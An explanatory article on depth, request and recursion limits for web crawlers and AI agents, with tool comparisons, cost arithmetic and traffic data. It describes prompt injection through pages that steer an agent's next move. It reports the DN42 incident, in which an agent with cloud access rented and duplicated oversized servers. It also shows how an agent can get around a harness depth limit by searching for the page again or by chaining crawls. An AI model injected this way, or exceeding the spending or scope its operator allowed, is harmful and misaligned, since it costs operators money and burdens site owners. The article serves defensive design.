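# Limits on link depth, request counts and recursion for AI agents that scrape the web

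## How crawlers and web agents follow links

Limits on link depth, request counts and recursion set how far an automated program may go when it collects information from the web. Nearly every page links to other pages, and those link to more, so the program has no natural place to stop. Both web crawlers and AI agents have this problem. A web crawler downloads pages in bulk by a fixed procedure. Search engines use crawlers to build their indexes, and archives use them to keep copies of sites. An AI agent is a language model that works in a loop, calling tools such as a page fetcher and reading what they return. An agent asked to find every supplier of a part and list the prices does something very like a crawl, except that the model picks the links.

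Crawlers predate web agents and supplied much of the vocabulary. *Web Crawling* (Olston and Najork, 2010) traces them back to the spring of 1993, when Matthew Gray wrote the World Wide Web Wanderer to collect statistics about the web. By 1994, a crawler named MOMspider already limited the rate of its requests to each site.

### The crawler's loop

A crawl begins with one or more seeds, which are addresses that a person or another program supplies. The crawler puts them in the frontier, the queue of addresses it has found but not yet fetched. Then it repeats the same few steps:

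1. Take the next address from the frontier.
2. Fetch the page. This includes checking the site's robots.txt file, where the owner lists pages that crawlers should leave alone.
3. Extract the links from the page and rewrite each address in a standard form.
4. Drop every address that has turned up before.
5. Add the rest to the frontier and go back to step 1.

Step 4 depends on the rewriting in step 3 because one page can have several addresses. Capital letters in the site's name make no difference, and anything after a "#" only points to a place within the page. *Crawling the Web*, by Pant, Srinivasan and Menczer, lists several clean-up rules for addresses, because a crawler without them fetches the same page again under each new spelling. Step 4 also needs a record of every address the crawler has discovered, including those still waiting in the frontier. If the record held only the pages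 already fetched, an address that fifty pages link to could enter the frontier fifty times.

The type of queue determines the order of the crawl. If the oldest address always comes out first, the crawler works in breadth-first order, fetching everything one link away from the seeds before anything two links away. Alternatively, the crawler can score each address by how useful it looks and fetch the best one next.

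Pant and colleagues end the loop when the crawler has fetched a set number of pages or when the frontier, the queue of addresses waiting to be fetched, is empty. In practice the frontier rarely empties. If an average page has seven links to pages not seen before, each fetch removes one address from the queue and adds seven. Pant and colleagues estimate that around 60,000 addresses are still waiting after 10,000 pages.

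### The agent's loop

An agent consists of a model, which produces text, and a harness, an ordinary program that runs the model and can carry out or refuse the tool calls it requests. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how this works in OpenAI's coding agent, and web agents follow the same pattern. The harness sends the model a prompt containing the user's request and a description of the available tools. The model replies with either a final answer or a request for a tool call. If it requests a call, the harness executes it, appends the result to the prompt and queries the model again. The loop ends when the model replies without requesting a tool call.

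Suppose a user wants the opening hours of every branch of a city library. The model requests the library's home page, and the harness fetches it and adds the text to the prompt. The text includes a link labelled "Branches", so the model requests that page, and then perhaps the page of each branch in turn. It could stop and answer after any of these steps. Anthropic's *Web fetch tool* describes a tool that lets the model decide when to fetch, but only from addresses that have already appeared in the conversation, whether in the user's message, in search results or on an earlier page. An agent under that rule moves through the web much as a crawler does, starting from seed addresses and following links.

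A web agent keeps much looser records than a crawler. The loop that Bolin describes contains no frontier and no record of addresses seen. Unvisited links remain in the text that the model has already read, and the agent can fetch the same page twice unless a developer adds a check to the harness. But the agent can judge which links to follow. A breadth-first crawler fetches the library's privacy policy along with its opening hours because the home page links to both, whereas a model can read the labels and skip the policy. For a narrow question, this often saves more requests than any limit would.

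Developers can set a limit in the model's prompt or in the harness. The model may not follow a prompt instruction such as "Read no more than ten pages", whereas a counter in the harness that refuses the eleventh fetch is a hard limit. Anthropic's *How the agent loop works*, the documentation for its agent-building kit, explains that developers can intercept, change or block any tool call before it runs. When a call is blocked, the model receives a rejection message instead of the result, and it typically tries another approach or reports that it could not continue.

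### Every page costs tokens

Each additional page takes a crawler a little bandwidth and some disk space, but an agent has to read the page, which uses tokens, the small units of text that a model processes and its provider bills for. Anthropic estimates that an average web page of 10 kilobytes uses about 2,500 tokens, a large documentation page of 100 kilobytes about 25,000, and a research paper PDF of 500 kilobytes about 125,000.

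Those figures count each page once, but the agent's loop sends earlier pages back to the model at every later step. If an agent reads 20 average pages, one per step, the model receives one page at the first step, two at the second and 20 at the last. That makes 210 page-readings, or 525,000 tokens, compared with 50,000 if each page were read once. (This leaves out the instructions and the model's own output.) In general, the total grows with the square of the number of pages. Bolin acknowledges the problem and describes the usual remedy, prompt caching, in which the provider reuses its earlier computation for the unchanged part of the prompt. The work of running the model then grows only in proportion to the prompt's length, which makes long runs affordable, though they still cost money.

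A model also has a context window, the largest number of tokens it can handle at once, and Bolin notes that hundreds of tool calls could exhaust it. OpenAI's harness replaces the history with a shorter version once it passes a threshold, so the window no longer happens to stop long runs. The shorter version may well omit some addresses the agent has already visited, which is a good reason to keep the list of visited addresses in the harness.

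### A page can give the model instructions

Another difference is that an agent's model reads a page's text to choose its next move, while a crawler extracts links and stores the text without acting on what it says. Text in a page or tool result that the model takes as an instruction is called prompt injection. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reports that early attacks could be as crude as editing a Wikipedia article to include a direct order to AI agents. Newer models fall for this less often, and attackers have moved on to methods closer to the tricks con artists use. In 2025, outside researchers reported an attack on ChatGPT that placed its instructions in a plausible office email about a restructuring. In testing, it worked half the time when the user had asked for research into the day's emails.

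*Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, by David C of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, explains why prompt injection is hard to fix. In SQL injection, an attacker types a database command into a form field. Database engineers solved that problem by making the engine treat commands and data differently. A language model has no such division, because it predicts the next token from all the text so far, including both the user's request and a stranger's web page. David C thinks it quite possible that nobody will ever fully fix prompt injection, and he advises developers to rely more on safeguards outside the model that constrain what the system can do.

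A page might include a statement that its list continues over the next 500 pages and that a correct answer requires all of them, and this might be true. But if the model alone decides when to stop, whoever wrote the page has some influence over that decision just by including the statement. The page's text doesn't affect a counter in the harness, which is about the simplest safeguard of the kind that David C recommends.

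### Three limits and what each one bounds

Link depth is the number of links a program has followed from a seed to reach a page. The seed has depth 0, and each newly found page has a depth one greater than the page on which the program found it. A program with a depth limit ignores links beyond a certain depth, but the limit does not directly cap the number of pages within that depth.

A request cap limits how many fetches an agent can make per task, site or period. Anthropic's fetch tool sets this cap with "max_uses", and any fetch attempted beyond it returns an error. The cap doesn't limit the size of each fetch. Ten average web pages come to about 25,000 tokens and ten long PDF papers to about 1.25 million, which is why the tool has a separate setting that cuts off long documents.

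A recursion limit can restrict how many times an agent may repeat its loop, or how many levels of sub-agents (agents that another agent starts to do part of its task) may exist. Developers often express the loop limit as a maximum number of turns, but definitions of a turn differ. Anthropic counts one round trip between model and tools as a turn, whereas Bolin counts everything from the user's message to the final answer, which may include hundreds of tool calls. Even under Anthropic's definition, a limit on turns doesn't cap the number of pages fetched, because a model can request several tool calls at once. For example, ten turns with five fetches each make 50 pages.

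A crawl can reach many pages at a small depth, for example when every page has 20 links to pages the crawler has not seen before.

| Link depth | New pages | Total so far |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 20 | 21 |
| 2 | 400 | 421 |
| 3 | 8,000 | 8,421 |

If every page has 20 new links, an agent limited to a depth of three links can reach 8,421 pages, including the starting page. At 2,500 tokens a page, reading each page once would take about 21 million tokens. One more level would bring the total to 168,421 pages. For b new links per page and a maximum depth of d, the total is 1 + b + b² + … + bᵈ, so nearly all the pages are at the last level, and each extra level multiplies the work by roughly b.

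The result depends heavily on b. With seven new links per page, depth 3 covers only 400 pages. In 2025 data from HTTP Archive, a project that tracks how people build websites, the median desktop page had 43 links to its own site and six to other sites. If those 43 were all new, depth 3 would cover 81,400 pages of that site. They won't all be new, because many of a page's links are in a menu that recurs across the site, and step 4 of the crawl loop drops the repeats. Twenty is therefore a modest assumption, but it can still overestimate the total for a small site, since a crawl of a 300-page site can't cover more than 300 pages. Whoever sets the depth limit usually doesn't know b in advance, and so doesn't know how many pages the limit permits.

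A request cap directly limits how many requests a crawler makes. With a cap of 50 and 20 links per page, a breadth-first crawler fetches the seed page, all 20 pages at depth 1 and 29 of the 400 pages at depth 2, then stops.

### Why "until finished" is not a stopping rule

A crawler with no limits can, given time, fetch every page of a site made of stored files, because the files are finite in number. But many sites build each page when it is requested, and the page contains links to further addresses for which the server will build pages in the same way. Baeza-Yates and Castillo point out in *Crawling the Infinite Web* that such a site can in principle create a very large number of pages. Olston and Najork go further, saying that for crawling purposes "the web can be considered infinite".

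A web calendar can keep a crawler going forever if each month's page links to the month before and the month after. A crawler that starts at the current month finds two new addresses. When it fetches next month's page it finds one more, and when it fetches last month's it finds another. The frontier never holds more than two addresses, so the crawl looks under control, but the frontier never empties. Checking for addresses already seen doesn't help, because every address is new. A depth limit of three ends this crawl after seven pages, and without some limit it would never end. The crawler also can't recognise the waste beforehand. Filter links in online shops pose a similar problem. According to Google's *Managing crawling of faceted navigation URLs*, crawlers cannot tell whether such an address is useful without fetching it first.

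An agent is more likely than a simple crawler to escape this kind of trap, because a capable model that reads an empty calendar page for March 2391 will probably give up. A crawler finishes when its queue is empty, but according to Anthropic's *Loop engineering*, an ordinary agent loop stops when the model judges that it has completed the task or needs more context. That judgement is more reliable when the task is clear. "Find the library's opening hours" has an obvious end, while "collect everything about this company" has none, because another page might always add something. According to Anthropic's documentation for its agent kit, an unlimited loop is fine for a well-defined task but can run long on an open-ended one. The kit nonetheless sets no default limit on turns or spending, and Anthropic's fetch tool has no default cap on fetches, so the model decides when to stop unless the developer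 changes these settings.

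## What goes wrong when an agent has no limit

If the model alone decides when to stop, a bad decision can harm both the operator, who starts the agent and pays for the tokens, servers and other services it uses, and the owners of the sites it visits, whose servers have to answer its requests. The operator's losses are easier to document because they appear on a bill.

### The DN42 bill

The best-documented case dates from May 2026 and concerns DN42, a hobby network whose members practise with the technology that runs the internet's backbone. *AI Agent Bankrupted Their Operator While Trying to Scan DN42* (Lan Tian, 2026) describes how it began. An operator had told an AI agent to join the network and create an index of it. The agent's instructions barred it from writing code in repositories, so on 9 May it posted a message on the site where DN42 keeps its registry, asking an administrator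 to do the registration work. It said it had a deadline the following week, when its access key for Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's server rental business, would expire.

An index like this requires port scanning, which means probing machines to find out which services they offer. Port scanning is different from web scraping, but both can involve sending at least one request to each of a great many addresses, with no obvious point at which the job is complete. DN42's members don't generally object to scans. According to Lan Tian, people who scan the network usually announce it on the mailing list first, let others opt out and keep to a reasonable request rate.

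The agent had full access to its operator's AWS account. InfoQ's *AI Agents with Cloud Credentials Are Outrunning Billing Guardrails* (2026) reports that the agent decided it needed five servers, each with 48 virtual processors and a 22.5-gigabit network connection, plus load balancers to share out the traffic, so that it could scan at 20 gigabits per second with capacity to spare. It then applied its setup template repeatedly, which duplicated the servers and load balancers. About a day later, the operator noticed a card charge of $6,531.30 and shut the agent down. AWS eventually reduced the bill to $1,894. DN42's members estimated that a rented server costing $5 a month could have done the work.

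More hardware would not have helped if the aim was to probe every address. Lan Tian's account includes a calculation for the address block fd00::/8, which contains 2¹²⁰ addresses, or about 1.3 × 10³⁶. At 20 gigabits per second and 500 bits per probe, the agent could send 40 million probes a second, and the scan would take about 10²¹ years. The task only made sense with a short list of targets, and an agent starting from such a list would have had no reason to rent five large servers.

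Kelly points out, in a blog post for a company that sells controls for agents, that the story relies on Lan Tian's write-up and the operator's own messages, because outsiders cannot check the original request or the email about the bill. Some DN42 members also tried using tarpits, which are pages built to waste a scraper's time, on the agent, so this is not a perfectly clean example of an agent overspending by itself. The story is still plausible, because an agent with full access to a cloud account can rent whatever the account allows.

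### Which limit would have stopped it

Several controls could have ended the DN42 run, at very different points.

| Control | When it acts | Result in the DN42 case |
|---|---|---|
| Account rule that forbids large servers | At the first request for one | No large server starts |
| Cap of one on applying the setup template | At the second attempt | Five servers start, with no copies |
| Alert when a large server starts | Within minutes | The operator can shut it down, if they see the alert |
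| Spending budget in AWS | Up to a day late | The warning arrives at about the same time as the charge |
| Expiry of the AWS key | The following week | About $46,000 spent by then, at the same daily rate |

The operator seems to have had only one of these, the key's expiry date. The account rule is the strongest. Tobias Schmidt, an AWS consultant whom InfoQ quotes, recommends it because an agent that can launch only small servers can do only limited damage. The cap on the template would also have prevented most of the loss. AWS's list price for that type of server is roughly $2 an hour, so the first five would have cost about $250 a day. The rest of the bill must have come from the copies, the load balancers and data charges.

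A spending budget would have been nearly useless here, because AWS's budget tool relies on billing data that can lag by up to 24 hours. AWS's activity log records the start of a server within minutes. InfoQ describes a second case in which late billing data hid the spending, though no agent was at fault. Attackers stole a three-person agency's access keys and used them to run language models. The agency, which normally paid AWS $10 to $15 a month, received a $14,000 charge for a single day.

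The usual limits on web scraping would have given only partial protection here. A link depth limit would have had no effect, because the agent followed no links to rent its servers. A request cap that counts only page fetches would not have counted its calls to AWS. A limit on turns would have stopped the agent from reapplying the template indefinitely, but a single tool call can start five servers, and those servers keep costing money after the agent's loop has ended. So a limit protects the operator only if it covers whatever costs money. For an agent whose only tool is a page fetcher, that is mostly tokens. Once the agent can also rent servers or buy data, a page limit does not cap the largest costs.

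According to the chat logs, the operator concluded that they needed a better agent next time. That may be partly right, since a more capable model would probably have chosen a smaller server. But the operator would still be relying on the model's judgement for every purchase, whereas an account rule against large servers is free and works with any model. DN42's members banned the agent and made a rule that only real people can take part.

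### Overspending at larger companies

Large companies have this problem too. Constantin (2026), in *Amazon's $1.8m Claude blunder shows AI's runaway costs*, reports from Amazon's internal metrics that the company spent $1.8 million on one job using Anthropic's Claude models. The job went 860% over budget and still failed, which implies a planned cost of about $200,000. The job may not have involved the web, so it is only indirect evidence about scraping, but it suggests that a budget doesn't help much if nothing stops the work when the money runs out.

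Goldstuck (2026), in *AWS re:Invent*, reports that AWS's chief executive, Matt Garman, said in December 2026 that unpredictable AI bills were holding back the adoption of autonomous agents. Garman has a commercial interest in saying so, because AWS sells tools for controlling these costs. But AWS also sells computing power, and a supplier would not normally volunteer that its customers are afraid of the bill.

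Security specialists call the general problem "unbounded consumption". OWASP, a community organisation whose risk lists are widely used, places it tenth on its 2025 list of the most serious risks for applications built on language models. Singh, Abuadbba and colleagues (2026), in *Shifting from Injection to Interaction*, summarise the risk as instability or excessive resource costs. They match it to two entries in a standard catalogue of software weaknesses, one for uncontrolled use of resources and one for loops that repeat too many times. They also connect it with attacks in which someone deliberately runs up a victim's bill. The DN42 agent reached a similar result with its operator's permission. The OWASP category mainly concerns whoever runs the model and largely excludes the costs to the sites that an agent visits.

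### Tens of thousands of requests for one address

Site owners see only the requests that arrive, and often cannot tell who sent them or why. In September 2026, Nolan (2026) reported a case at Vanderbilt University in Tennessee, where the public statistics page showed that agents had requested a single campus news address tens of thousands of times (*OpenAI's rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say*). A researcher, Kenneth DeGraff, linked some of this activity to a group of agents that appear to be OpenAI's. OpenAI did not immediately respond to Nolan's questions, so the attribution rests on outside researchers. Later that month, Riley (2026) reported a similar case in *Researcher links 16,000 scans of a UN statistics portal to OpenAI agents*.

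Tens of thousands of requests probably did the university's servers little harm, since a busy site handles that many in an hour. The case matters more because it shows a pattern that some limits miss. A depth limit cannot stop an agent from asking for the same page again, because the page's depth never changes. A record of visited addresses, like the one a crawler keeps, would catch exact repeats but could miss an address that varies slightly each time. A cap on requests per site would have ended the run in either case. With a cap of 100, each agent would have stopped after 100 requests to the university, although a large group of agents could still send thousands unless they shared one count.

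### What the load does to a small site

Automated traffic can be a serious burden for a site with no income. The blog *Ramblings of a Tampa engineer* (2026) gives counts from the server logs of a small fan site about the video game Halo Infinite. Between 17 and 31 May 2026, the site received 29.3 million requests, and the owner classified 52% of them as non-human. OpenAI's GPTBot, which collects training data, sent 4.6 million requests, an average of about 3.5 per second and 17 times as many as Googlebot, the crawler for Google's search engine. Apple's, Meta's and Amazon's bots each sent between 2 million and just over 3 million.

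By May 2026, the site was getting around two million requests a day, which was pushing the owner's equipment to its limits. Four years earlier, the owner had complained about 50,000 a day. About 940,000 of the daily requests in 2026 were counted as "human", which seems very high for a fan site about a game from 2021, so some probably came from programs that did not identify themselves as bots.

Request counts can also understate the load on a site, because some pages take more resources to serve than others. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, described this problem in an April 2025 post about crawlers. It keeps copies of popular pages in data centres near its readers, but requests for obscure pages have to travel to a central data centre, which uses more resources. People mostly read popular pages, while crawlers go through everything. Bots accounted for about 35% of Wikimedia's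 page views but at least 65% of its most resource-intensive traffic. The bandwidth used to download images and video had also grown by 50% since January 2024. An agent asked to collect every article on a minor subject can have the same effect, because it will request pages that few readers have opened recently.

### How much of the traffic comes from agents

Most of the load on the fan site came from crawlers, and agents working for a user made up at most a small part of what the owner could identify. Published traffic figures often don't clearly separate the two. The most widely quoted figure comes from Cloudflare, a company that handles traffic for millions of websites. In June 2026, its chief executive, Matthew Prince, announced that bots had overtaken people online, and Tom's Hardware reported the split as 57.5% bots to 42.5% people. The Next Web's *Dead internet theory becomes measurable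 fact as AI agents flood the web* later put the bot share at nearly 58%.

Cloudflare Radar's *Worldwide Overview*, the company's public dashboard, defines the 57.5% figure as bots' share of requests for HTML pages, the files that hold a web page's text and layout. It leaves out video and most of what phone apps do. It also counts every kind of bot, including search engine crawlers and programs that check whether a site is working. Wheatley (2026), in *AI agent web traffic has surpassed that of humans*, took Prince to mean systems that search the web for chatbot users, but the dashboard's definition doesn't separate those from other bots, and Prince himself called the data "a bit messy". In 2025, AI bots averaged only 4.2% of HTML requests on Cloudflare's network, according to VPNCentral's *Bots Now Outpace Humans in Cloudflare's Web Page Traffic Data*. Their share has very likely grown since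 then, but the 57.5% figure doesn't show by how much.

Cloudflare has also sorted crawler requests by purpose. According to its *Content Independence Day, one year on*, crawlers that collect training data made 52% of these requests in June 2026, up from 22% in spring 2025. Crawlers that mix training, search and work for agents made more than 36%. All other crawlers, including pure search crawlers, made less than 12%. Requests from agents acting for users must be in that last group or the mixed group, but their share of the mixed group is unknown.

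DataDome, another security company, uses the term "AI agent" for nearly all of this traffic, including training crawlers. *Half the AI bot traffic hammering your website comes from Meta* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that DataDome counted nearly 25 billion AI agent requests in the third quarter of 2026, up from 12.2 billion in the first quarter and 17.7 billion in the second. But two Meta crawlers sent 12.4 billion of the third-quarter requests. Agentic browsers, in which a model operates a web browser for a user, sent 58.2 million requests in September, about 0.7% of the quarter's monthly average for all AI agents.

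A third company, HUMAN Security, found something similar in its data for 2025. According to the summary of its report in *Agents Surf the AI-Written Web*, training crawlers produced 68% of AI-driven traffic, and agents that carry out tasks in a browser produced only 1.7%. Nearly all the rest came from scrapers that collect data for immediate use, which could include an agent gathering prices for its user. Scraper traffic grew by 597%, according to Fortune (2026).

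All three companies sell protection against bots, so they benefit when site owners worry about them. Cloudflare's *The Internet has a second audience* (2026), for example, reports that bots send more than half of the company's traffic and also announces tools to block them or charge them for access. This doesn't mean the counts are false, but it may explain why the headlines tend to use the broadest category. DataDome's numbers also come from a little over 400 large customers, who may not be representative of the web as a whole.

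Limits on individual agents would therefore remove only a small part of today's automated load, because most of it comes from crawlers whose owners decide centrally how much to fetch. But the agents' part is growing fast. DataDome's count for agentic browsers more than quadrupled in a month, from 12.5 million in August, partly because Meta launched its Muse agent to the public in late September. The true number is probably higher, since some agents use an ordinary browser and do not identify themselves as bots, as Pogorelec notes.

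### Legal exposure

An operator whose agent sends too many requests may also face a lawsuit. In the classic American case, *eBay v. Bidder's Edge* (2000), a federal court in California ruled against an auction-comparison site whose crawler visited eBay about 100,000 times a day. At its peak this was only about 1.5% of the requests that eBay received, but the judge still ordered the company to stop, partly because other crawlers might follow its example and together overload the site. The legal basis was trespass to chattels, or interference with someone else's property, in this case eBay's servers. In 2003, California's Supreme Court narrowed that claim in *Intel v. Hamidi* by requiring actual or threatened harm to the computer system, so request counts and server load became important evidence. For comparison, GPTBot sent the Halo fan site about three times as many requests a day as Bidder's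 Edge sent eBay, and they made up 16% of that site's traffic. A newer dispute depends much less on volume. In November 2025, Amazon sued Perplexity, an AI company whose Comet browser includes an agent that can shop in a user's Amazon account. In March 2026, a federal judge ordered Perplexity to keep the agent out of those accounts, reasoning that the agent had the users' permission but not Amazon's. An appeals court paused the order later that month. A request cap would help an operator defend against a claim like eBay's, but not against a claim that the agent should not have been on the site at all.

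## Limiting how many links deep an agent may go

To enforce a depth limit, a crawler stores a depth with every address in its frontier. This adds two steps to the basic crawl loop, after the crawler has extracted a page's links and before it drops the addresses it has already seen:

1. Give each link a depth one greater than that of the page it is on.
2. Drop the link if its depth is over the limit.

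An early version of *depth.py*, the depth counter in the widely used open-source crawler Scrapy, needs only a few lines for both steps. The crawler knows a link's depth before fetching it, so it makes no requests for pages beyond the limit. It should record an address as seen only after the depth check passes. Otherwise, the crawler would skip a link it first found beyond the limit, even when the same link appears again near the start.

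### Why the order of fetching matters

Even with that precaution, a crawler can miss pages that are within its limit. Suppose page A links to B and C, B also links to C, and C links to D. With a limit of 2, the crawler should fetch all four pages, because D is two links from A by way of C. A breadth-first crawler does this. A depth-first crawler follows one path as far as the limit allows before it tries the next, so it may reach C through B first, stop there, and miss D.

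| Step | Depth-first | Breadth-first |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Fetch A at depth 0 | Fetch A at depth 0 |
| 2 | Fetch B at depth 1 | Fetch B at depth 1 |
| 3 | Fetch C at depth 2, through B | Fetch C at depth 1 |
| 4 | Drop D, which would have depth 3 | Fetch D at depth 2 |
| 5 | Return to A and skip its link to C, already seen | Finish |

The depth-first crawl misses a page but ends without an error. The sample code in HyperLLM's tutorial page *Depth Limitation* has the same fault. Its function fetches a page and then calls itself for each link, with a depth limit of 2 and a single record of visited pages.

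On a real site the loss can be much larger than one page, because the same menu appears on almost every page. If a home page links to 20 sections, and each section page links to the other 19 and to 20 articles of its own, all 421 pages are within two links of the home page. The sample code would fetch the home page and the first section, then reach the other 19 sections through the first section's menu, at depth 2. It would drop all their articles as too deep, fetching 41 pages and missing 380.

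The page loader in LangChain, a popular toolkit for building applications on language models, works similarly. Its default depth of 2 covers only the start page and the pages it links to, which is too shallow for the fault to appear. If a developer raised the depth to 3 to get one more level, this loader too would find only 41 of the 421 pages.

Scrapy's *Scheduler* describes a crawler that is also depth-first by default but checks for duplicates when an address enters the queue. Once Scrapy has read the home page in this example, all 20 sections are in its queue at depth 1, and it ignores later links to them. It can still record too great a depth for a page when the shorter route runs through another page it hasn't fetched yet, but only if the depth limit is at least 3.

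The simplest remedy is to crawl in breadth-first order, so that the first route found to a page is also a shortest one. *Recursive Download*, a section of the manual for the download program GNU Wget, says that Wget uses this order for web pages. Scrapy uses it only if two settings are changed. Fetching pages in parallel weakens the guarantee, since a slow page at depth 1 may arrive after a fast one at depth 2. A crawler can avoid this by finishing each level before starting the next, but then it has to wait for the slowest page at each level.

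Alternatively, the crawler can fetch pages in any order and correct their recorded depths later. When it finds a shorter route to C, it lowers C's depth and recalculates the depth of everything C links to. If it saved C's links, it doesn't need to fetch C again.

Breadth-first order also tends to reach popular pages early, which helps if something else cuts the crawl short. Najork and Wiener (2001), in *Breadth-first search crawling yields high-quality pages*, studied a 58-day crawl of 328 million pages. They ranked pages by PageRank, which scores a page by the links that point to it and by the scores of the pages those links come from. The crawler had fetched 91 of the top 100 pages by the end of the first day. The web has changed a great deal since then. The result is also a stronger argument for using breadth-first order in search engines than in agents, because a popular page may be useless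 for a narrow question.

### What 0 and 2 mean in different tools

Most tools call the start page depth 0, but some don't, so a developer who copies a setting from one tool to another can easily get a level too many or too few. Lumar, a service for auditing websites, calls the start page level 1. LlamaIndex, a toolkit for language models, numbers it −1 in its *remote depth* code, so the pages that the start page links to are at 0. LangChain, another such toolkit, numbers the start page 0 but stops when the depth equals the limit, which has the same effect as starting at 1.

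The value 0 causes more trouble because its meaning varies between tools. In the software company Spatie's crawler, a limit of 0 means the start page only. In Scrapy's *Settings*, it means no limit at all. Scrapy's old code compares depths only if the limit is a number other than zero, so a limit of 0 turns the check off. GNU Wget's *Recursive Retrieval Options* also defines 0 as no limit, and notes that a user might expect to get a single page. A cautious developer who sets the limit to 0 could therefore start a crawl with no depth limit.

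Sitemaps, the files in which site owners list their pages for crawlers, can weaken a depth limit. According to Firecrawl's *What is crawl depth limit?*, the company's crawler assigns depth 0 to the start page and every page in the sitemap. If an online shop lists 10,000 products in its sitemap, a limit of 1 would cover all 10,000 and everything they link to. Lumar doesn't apply its level limit to sitemap crawls.

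| Tool | A limit of 2 reaches | A limit of 0 means |
|---|---|---|
| Scrapy | Pages two links away | No limit |
| GNU Wget | Pages two links away | No limit |
| Spatie | Pages two links away | Start page only |
| Firecrawl | Pages two links from the start page or from any page in the sitemap | Start page and sitemap pages |
| LangChain | Pages one link away | No pages at all |
| Lumar | Pages one link away | Not allowed; the minimum is 1 |
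| LlamaIndex | Pages three links away | Pages one link away |

A few tools define "depth" differently. Algolia's *maxDepth*, a setting in the search company's crawler, uses path depth, the number of segments in the address, so example.com/foo has depth 1 and example.com/foo/bar has depth 2. SearchStax's *Crawl Depth* warns against confusing this with link depth, because a page one click from the start may have a longer address than a page several clicks away. One advantage of path depth for agents is that a harness can work it out from the address alone, without knowing how the agent got there. But a limit on path depth wouldn't stop a crawl of an endless calendar whose addresses differ only in the month after a question mark, since that part adds no segments.

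### Redirects, embedded files and other sites

Besides following links, a crawler may be redirected to a new address or request the images and style files that most pages need to display properly. Whoever sets the limit has to decide whether these requests count towards it.

Heritrix, the Internet Archive's crawler, handles this by recording how it reached each address. The record, which Heritrix's *Glossary* calls a discovery path, has one letter for each step from the seed: L for an ordinary link, R for a redirect, E for an embedded file such as an image, and S for a form the crawler fills in and submits. Other letters cover sitemap entries, addresses guessed by convention, addresses in a page's scripts that may be embedded files, and preliminary requests such as the one for robots.txt.

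| Discovery path | What the crawler did | Link hops | All hops |
|---|---|---|---|
| (empty) | Started from a seed | 0 | 0 |
| LL | Followed two links | 2 | 2 |
| LRL | Followed a link, a redirect and another link | 2 | 3 |
| LS | Followed a link and submitted a form | 1 | 2 |
| LLLE | Fetched an image on a page three links away | 3 | 4 |

The link hop count is the number of Ls, which is closest to what most people mean by depth. It doesn't include form submissions, so a crawler could submit one form after another without increasing it. Heritrix's *Configuring Crawl Jobs* describes a rule that rejects an address if its total number of hops of all types exceeds a threshold. The default threshold was 20 in archive-crawler, the code of an early version. Archive-It, the Internet Archive's subscription service, now uses a limit of 100 hops, which is high enough to archive a long series of numbered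 pages.

Counting every hop can leave archived pages without their pictures. If the limit is three hops, an image with the path LLLE is one hop too far. *Class TransclusionDecideRule* (2021) documents a rule for including such files, which accepts an address if its path ends in at least one hop that isn't an ordinary link, up to a set maximum, usually between one and five. Heritrix applies its rules in order and follows the last one that accepts or rejects an address, so it includes the image only if this rule comes after the hop limit.

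Wget handles the same problem more simply, with the option "-p", which adds the files each page needs to display properly. Without it, Wget with a limit of 2 fetches a page two links away but omits that page's images, because they are three hops from the start.

Redirects usually don't count toward link depth. Scrapy follows them in the part of the program that downloads pages and counts depth in the part that handles the results, so a redirect should add no level. Redirects therefore need a separate cap, because two addresses can redirect to each other forever. Tutorialspoint's *scrapy other settings* gives Scrapy's default as 20 redirects per request. For crawls that cover many sites, Scrapy's *broad-crawls.rst* suggests turning redirects off, partly because a loop can make the crawler spend too much effort on one site.

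A depth limit alone doesn't restrict which sites an agent visits. Two links from a library's home page, it could be on a bookseller's site. Most tools therefore combine the limit with a rule about sites. By default, Archive-It leaves out links to other sites but includes images that a page embeds from them, and some of its settings allow one hop further. LangChain stays on the starting site unless the developer changes a setting, whereas LlamaIndex's loader follows links to other sites by default. LangChain warns that a malicious link could point a crawler at private servers inside the operator's own network. A lower depth limit doesn't prevent this, because the link may be on the first page.

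An agent has more reason than an archive to leave the starting site, since the best evidence for a claim is often in a source that the site cites. Allowing one link beyond the chosen sites seems a reasonable compromise for research. The harness should check the final address of any redirect, since a link that appears to stay on the site may lead off it.

### Default limits

Scrapy has no depth limit unless a developer sets one. Wget stops at five levels by default, but a site with 20 new links on every page could have about 3.4 million pages within that distance. Wget's option for copying a whole site removes the limit. Its manual warns that recursive downloads can overload servers and fill up the user's disk.

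Cloudflare takes a different approach in its crawl endpoint, a service that programs can call to have a site crawled. According to Cloudflare's */crawl*, the default depth limit is 100,000, which is also the maximum, but the default page limit is 10. A crawler has to fetch at least one page at each level, so with ten pages it can get no more than nine links from the start. Even if a developer raises the page limit to its maximum of 100,000, the crawl can't get past depth 99,999, so the default depth limit never takes effect and only the page limit restricts how deep the crawl goes.

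That is probably the better default for someone who hasn't thought about limits, because ten pages is a predictable amount, unlike five levels. But the endpoint takes addresses from the sitemap before it takes links from pages, so if the sitemap lists nine or more other pages, they may use up the allowance. A developer who wants the pages linked from the start page should tell the endpoint to ignore sitemaps. Cloudflare also leaves out other sites and subdomains (separate parts of a site, such as shop.example.com) unless the developer includes them.

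### What changes for an agent

A depth limit saves an agent less work than it saves a crawler. An agent that follows one link from each page can get 10 links deep in 11 requests, while a crawler that follows every link may need thousands of requests to cover depth 3. The better reason to limit an agent's depth is to keep it near the pages its user chose. But the limit works only if the harness can track the agent's depth, which is harder than tracking a crawler's.

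Every address in a crawler's queue is either a seed or a link from a page it has fetched. An agent can also reach pages by running a new search, typing an address from memory or submitting a form. In Scrapy's *Spider Middleware*, a request with no recorded depth gets depth 0, which is correct for a seed. If an agent's harness follows the same rule, each new search or typed address resets the depth count to 0.

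Suppose the limit is 2 and the harness refuses an agent's request for a page at depth 3. The agent then searches for the page's title, finds the page as the first result and reads it at depth 0. It may do this without trying to evade the limit.

Crawl tools have the same weakness. Glama's *crawl recursive* lists one that agents can call. The model supplies the starting address and can also set the maximum depth (3 by default) and the maximum number of pages (50 by default). If the agent starts a second crawl from one of the deepest pages of the first, it can get six links from where it began. Ten successive crawls could go 30 links deep and fetch 500 pages, with every call inside its limits. Because the model can also set a greater depth, the harness needs to check these numbers before it runs the tool.

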